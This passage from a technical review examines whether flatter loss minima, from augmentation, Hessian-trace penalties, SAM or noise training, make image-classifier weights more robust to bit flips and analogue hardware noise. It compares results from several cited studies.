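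Geiping and colleagues tested this on ResNet-18 networks trained on parts of CINIC-10, a larger relative of CIFAR-10. In some runs, every image received a new random alteration each time it was used. In others, each image had four fixed altered copies, and the batches contained either a random selection of copies or all four copies of each image. New alterations gave the most variation late in training, and putting all four copies in every batch gave the least. They then moved the trained weights in random directions until the loss on unaltered images reached 1.0. Networks with more variation late in training could have their weights moved further before reaching that loss. Networks trained on all four copies together ended up at sharper minima, as did those trained without augmentation.

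The two arrangements with fixed copies use the same images, so a difference between them can't come from how well the images cover the neighbourhood of the original. But a batch with all four copies also averages the gradient over more images, and the experiment does not separate the effect of randomness from that of batch size. The measure of flatness suits comparisons between networks better than Yoo and Yoon's, because it adjusts each direction to the size of the weights, so a network can't look flatter just because its weights are larger. This matters for bit flips in 8-bit weights, where the size of a flip grows with the range of the weights.

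Augmentation flattens the loss less as the training set grows. Geiping and colleagues found that the loss of ordinary networks becomes flatter with more data, and that all the augmentations they tried converge to similar flatness. This agrees with the weak effect of AugMix on ImageNet, which has over a million images. Defenders with little data would therefore gain the most from augmentation.

None of this can explain the Aegis result, because Aegis used augmentation to train only its internal classifiers, while basic ProFlip flips bits in the frozen main network.

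### Why a small radius says little about a sign bit

The loss can be flat close to the trained weights and steep further out. Suppose moving one weight by $a$ raises the loss by $a^2+40a^4$ in network A and by $4a^2$ in network B. At $a=0.05$, the rise is 0.003 in A and 0.010 in B, so A looks much flatter. At $a=0.5$, about the size of a sign flip in the earlier 8-bit example, the rise is 2.75 in A and 1.0 in B.

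The noise in Yoo and Yoon's test is near the small end of this range. Their ordinary CIFAR-10 network tolerated noise with a standard deviation of 0.0060, and the AugMix network tolerated 0.0086. In the 8-bit example, flipping the lowest bit moves a weight by 0.0039, the next bit by 0.0079 and the sign bit by 0.504. AugMix therefore helps the network tolerate changes about as large as a flip of the second-lowest bit, but a sign flip is nearly 60 times the standard deviation that the AugMix network tolerated.

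The comparison is a little unfair to flatness, because the noise disturbs every weight at once and a flip disturbs one. Suppose instead that the harm depends only on the average squared change per weight. If each bit flips with a small probability $p$, that average is about

$$p\,\Delta^2\sum_{j=0}^{7}4^j = 21{,}845\,p\,\Delta^2.$$

The ordinary network would then tolerate one random flip in about 9,400 bits and the AugMix network one in about 4,600. Doubling the tolerable error rate would help a chip designer who wants to run memory at a lower voltage. But sign bits contribute three quarters of the total, and the calculation treats a few huge errors as no worse than many tiny ones. The doubled tolerance would not help against an attacker, who chooses flips that do far more harm than average.

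### Lowering the curvature directly

If flatness protects weights, training that flattens the loss on purpose should reduce the damage from flipped bits. Pranto, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Hessian-aware Training for Enhancing DNNs Resilience to Parameter Corruptions*, tested this by penalising curvature. The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. Near a minimum, where the gradient is close to zero, moving weight $i$ by a small amount $a$ raises the loss by about

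$$\tfrac12 a^2 H_{ii}, \qquad\text{on average over } d \text{ weights}\qquad \frac{a^2}{2d}\,\mathrm{Tr}(H).$$

The trace, $\mathrm{Tr}(H)$, is the sum of the diagonal entries $H_{ii}$, so it measures the average harm from a small change to one weight. Computing the whole matrix would be far too slow. The method estimates the trace by averaging $v^{\top}Hv$ over random vectors $v$ whose entries are 1 or −1, and it adds the estimate to the loss:

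$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}(w) + \alpha\,\mathrm{Tr}(H).$$

To keep training stable, the method applies the penalty only when curvature rises above a threshold that it updates during training.

Pranto and colleagues then flipped single bits in 32-bit floating-point weights. They call a weight erratic if flipping one of its bits lowers accuracy by more than a tenth. They tested all 32 bits in the MNIST networks, but testing every bit of the CIFAR-10 network would have taken 503 days, so they tested only its exponent bits. For ImageNet, they tested only the highest exponent bit. The table gives percentages.

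| Network and dataset | Erratic weights, baseline | Erratic weights, curvature penalty | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, MNIST | 48.3 | 38.8 | 98.7 → 98.7 |
| LeNet, MNIST | 46.6 | 34.6 | 99.6 → 98.9 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 40.1 | 33.6 | 92.4 → 93.7 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 43.4 | 36.6 | 76.1 → 75.1 |
| DeiT-tiny, ImageNet | 43.7 | 36.8 | 72.2 → 71.9 |

The penalty helps on every network, but at least a third of the weights remain erratic. It helps more against an attacker who combines flips. With the penalty, the search from *Bit-Flip Attack* needed 31 flips instead of 13 to reduce an ImageNet ResNet-18 to guessing, and 29 instead of 11 for a ResNet-50. This could matter in practice, because Pranto and colleagues say a Rowhammer attack on well-protected memory is usually limited to 10 to 20 flips.

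It is surprising that the penalty helps with single flips at all. Most of the harmful ones hit the highest exponent bit, and curvature near the trained weights cannot predict the effect of such a huge jump. One possible explanation is that the penalty makes some weights irrelevant. If a neuron adds up its weighted inputs to get $z$, then

$$H_{ii} = x_i^2\,\frac{\partial^2\mathcal{L}}{\partial z^2}$$

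for a single image, where $x_i$ is the input that weight $i$ multiplies. Training can lower this by driving $x_i$ to zero, and a weight that always multiplies zero does no harm at any finite value. Pranto and colleagues did not test this idea, but their networks also kept their accuracy better when they removed the least important weights, as one would expect if fewer weights mattered. If this is how the penalty works, flatness accompanies the protection without being its cause, and augmentation might produce the one without the other.

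The penalty may not account for all of the improvement, because the networks being compared also differed in other ways. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the baseline used plain gradient descent, while the penalised networks used RMSProp, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight. On ImageNet, the erratic-weight tests compared ready-made networks with versions that had received further training.

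Pranto and colleagues mention no augmentation in their MNIST or CIFAR-10 training, so these experiments do not show whether the penalty adds anything to augmentation. The ready-made ImageNet networks were very probably trained with augmentation originally. If so, augmentation still left more than 43 percent of the tested weights in each network erratic.

SAM, which trains against small worst-case changes to the weights, did not help in the same tests. It left 48.6 percent of the small MNIST network's weights erratic, compared with 48.3 percent for the baseline. Pranto and colleagues conclude that existing ways of reducing sharpness do not protect against flipped bits. But SAM did not flatten this network by their own measure, the average trace, which was 134 with SAM and 124 without it. That difference was much smaller than the variation between measurements, and accuracy fell by more than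 a point. A better-tuned SAM might have done more. *Rotated Robustness* cites a separate study, *SAR*, whose title presents SAM as enhancing robustness to bit-flip errors, so the MNIST result should not be treated as conclusive.

### Small errors in every weight

The case for flatness is stronger where the hardware adds a small error to every weight. Analogue chips store weights as the electrical conductance of memory cells, which is never exact. *Incorruptible Neural Networks* (Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues, 2026) simulated this by adding Gaussian noise to the weights of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100. The noise was scaled to the largest weight in each filter, so a network couldn't gain tolerance simply by having larger weights. The paper compared ordinary training, SAM and training with random noise in the weights, which resembles training on random bit errors. The table gives accuracy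 in percent for the best setting of each method at each noise level.

| Noise in the test | Ordinary | SAM | Random noise in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.3 | 81.2 | 79.0 |
| 0.02 | 77.2 | 79.1 | 77.7 |
| 0.03 | 72.0 | 76.8 | 76.3 |
| 0.05 | 56.2 | 66.5 | 71.0 |
| 0.07 | 47.1 | 53.6 | 61.4 |

SAM is best up to a noise level of 0.03, but training on random noise is 7.8 points better at 0.07. Training SAM against larger weight changes did not close this gap. At the largest radius, its accuracy fell to 72.3 percent on intact weights and to 19.0 percent with noise of 0.07. Jacobson and colleagues attribute this to gradients that become so small early in training that the network stops improving. When they started with small changes and increased them gradually, SAM reached 60.2 percent at the highest noise level, but the same schedule raised accuracy for training on random noise to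 65.3 percent.

A noise level of 0.05 corresponds roughly to flipping about 0.2 percent of the bits in 8-bit weights at random, according to the average-squared-change calculation. SAM has already fallen behind at this level but remains well ahead of ordinary training, so a flatter minimum may still help against random faults if the approximation holds.

Simulations of two real memory technologies gave the same pattern. With SONOS flash, whose errors are small, SAM reached 80.3 percent accuracy, compared with 79.0 percent for training on random noise. With resistive memory, whose errors are about ten times larger, SAM reached 68.4 percent, compared with 74.0 percent for training on random noise.
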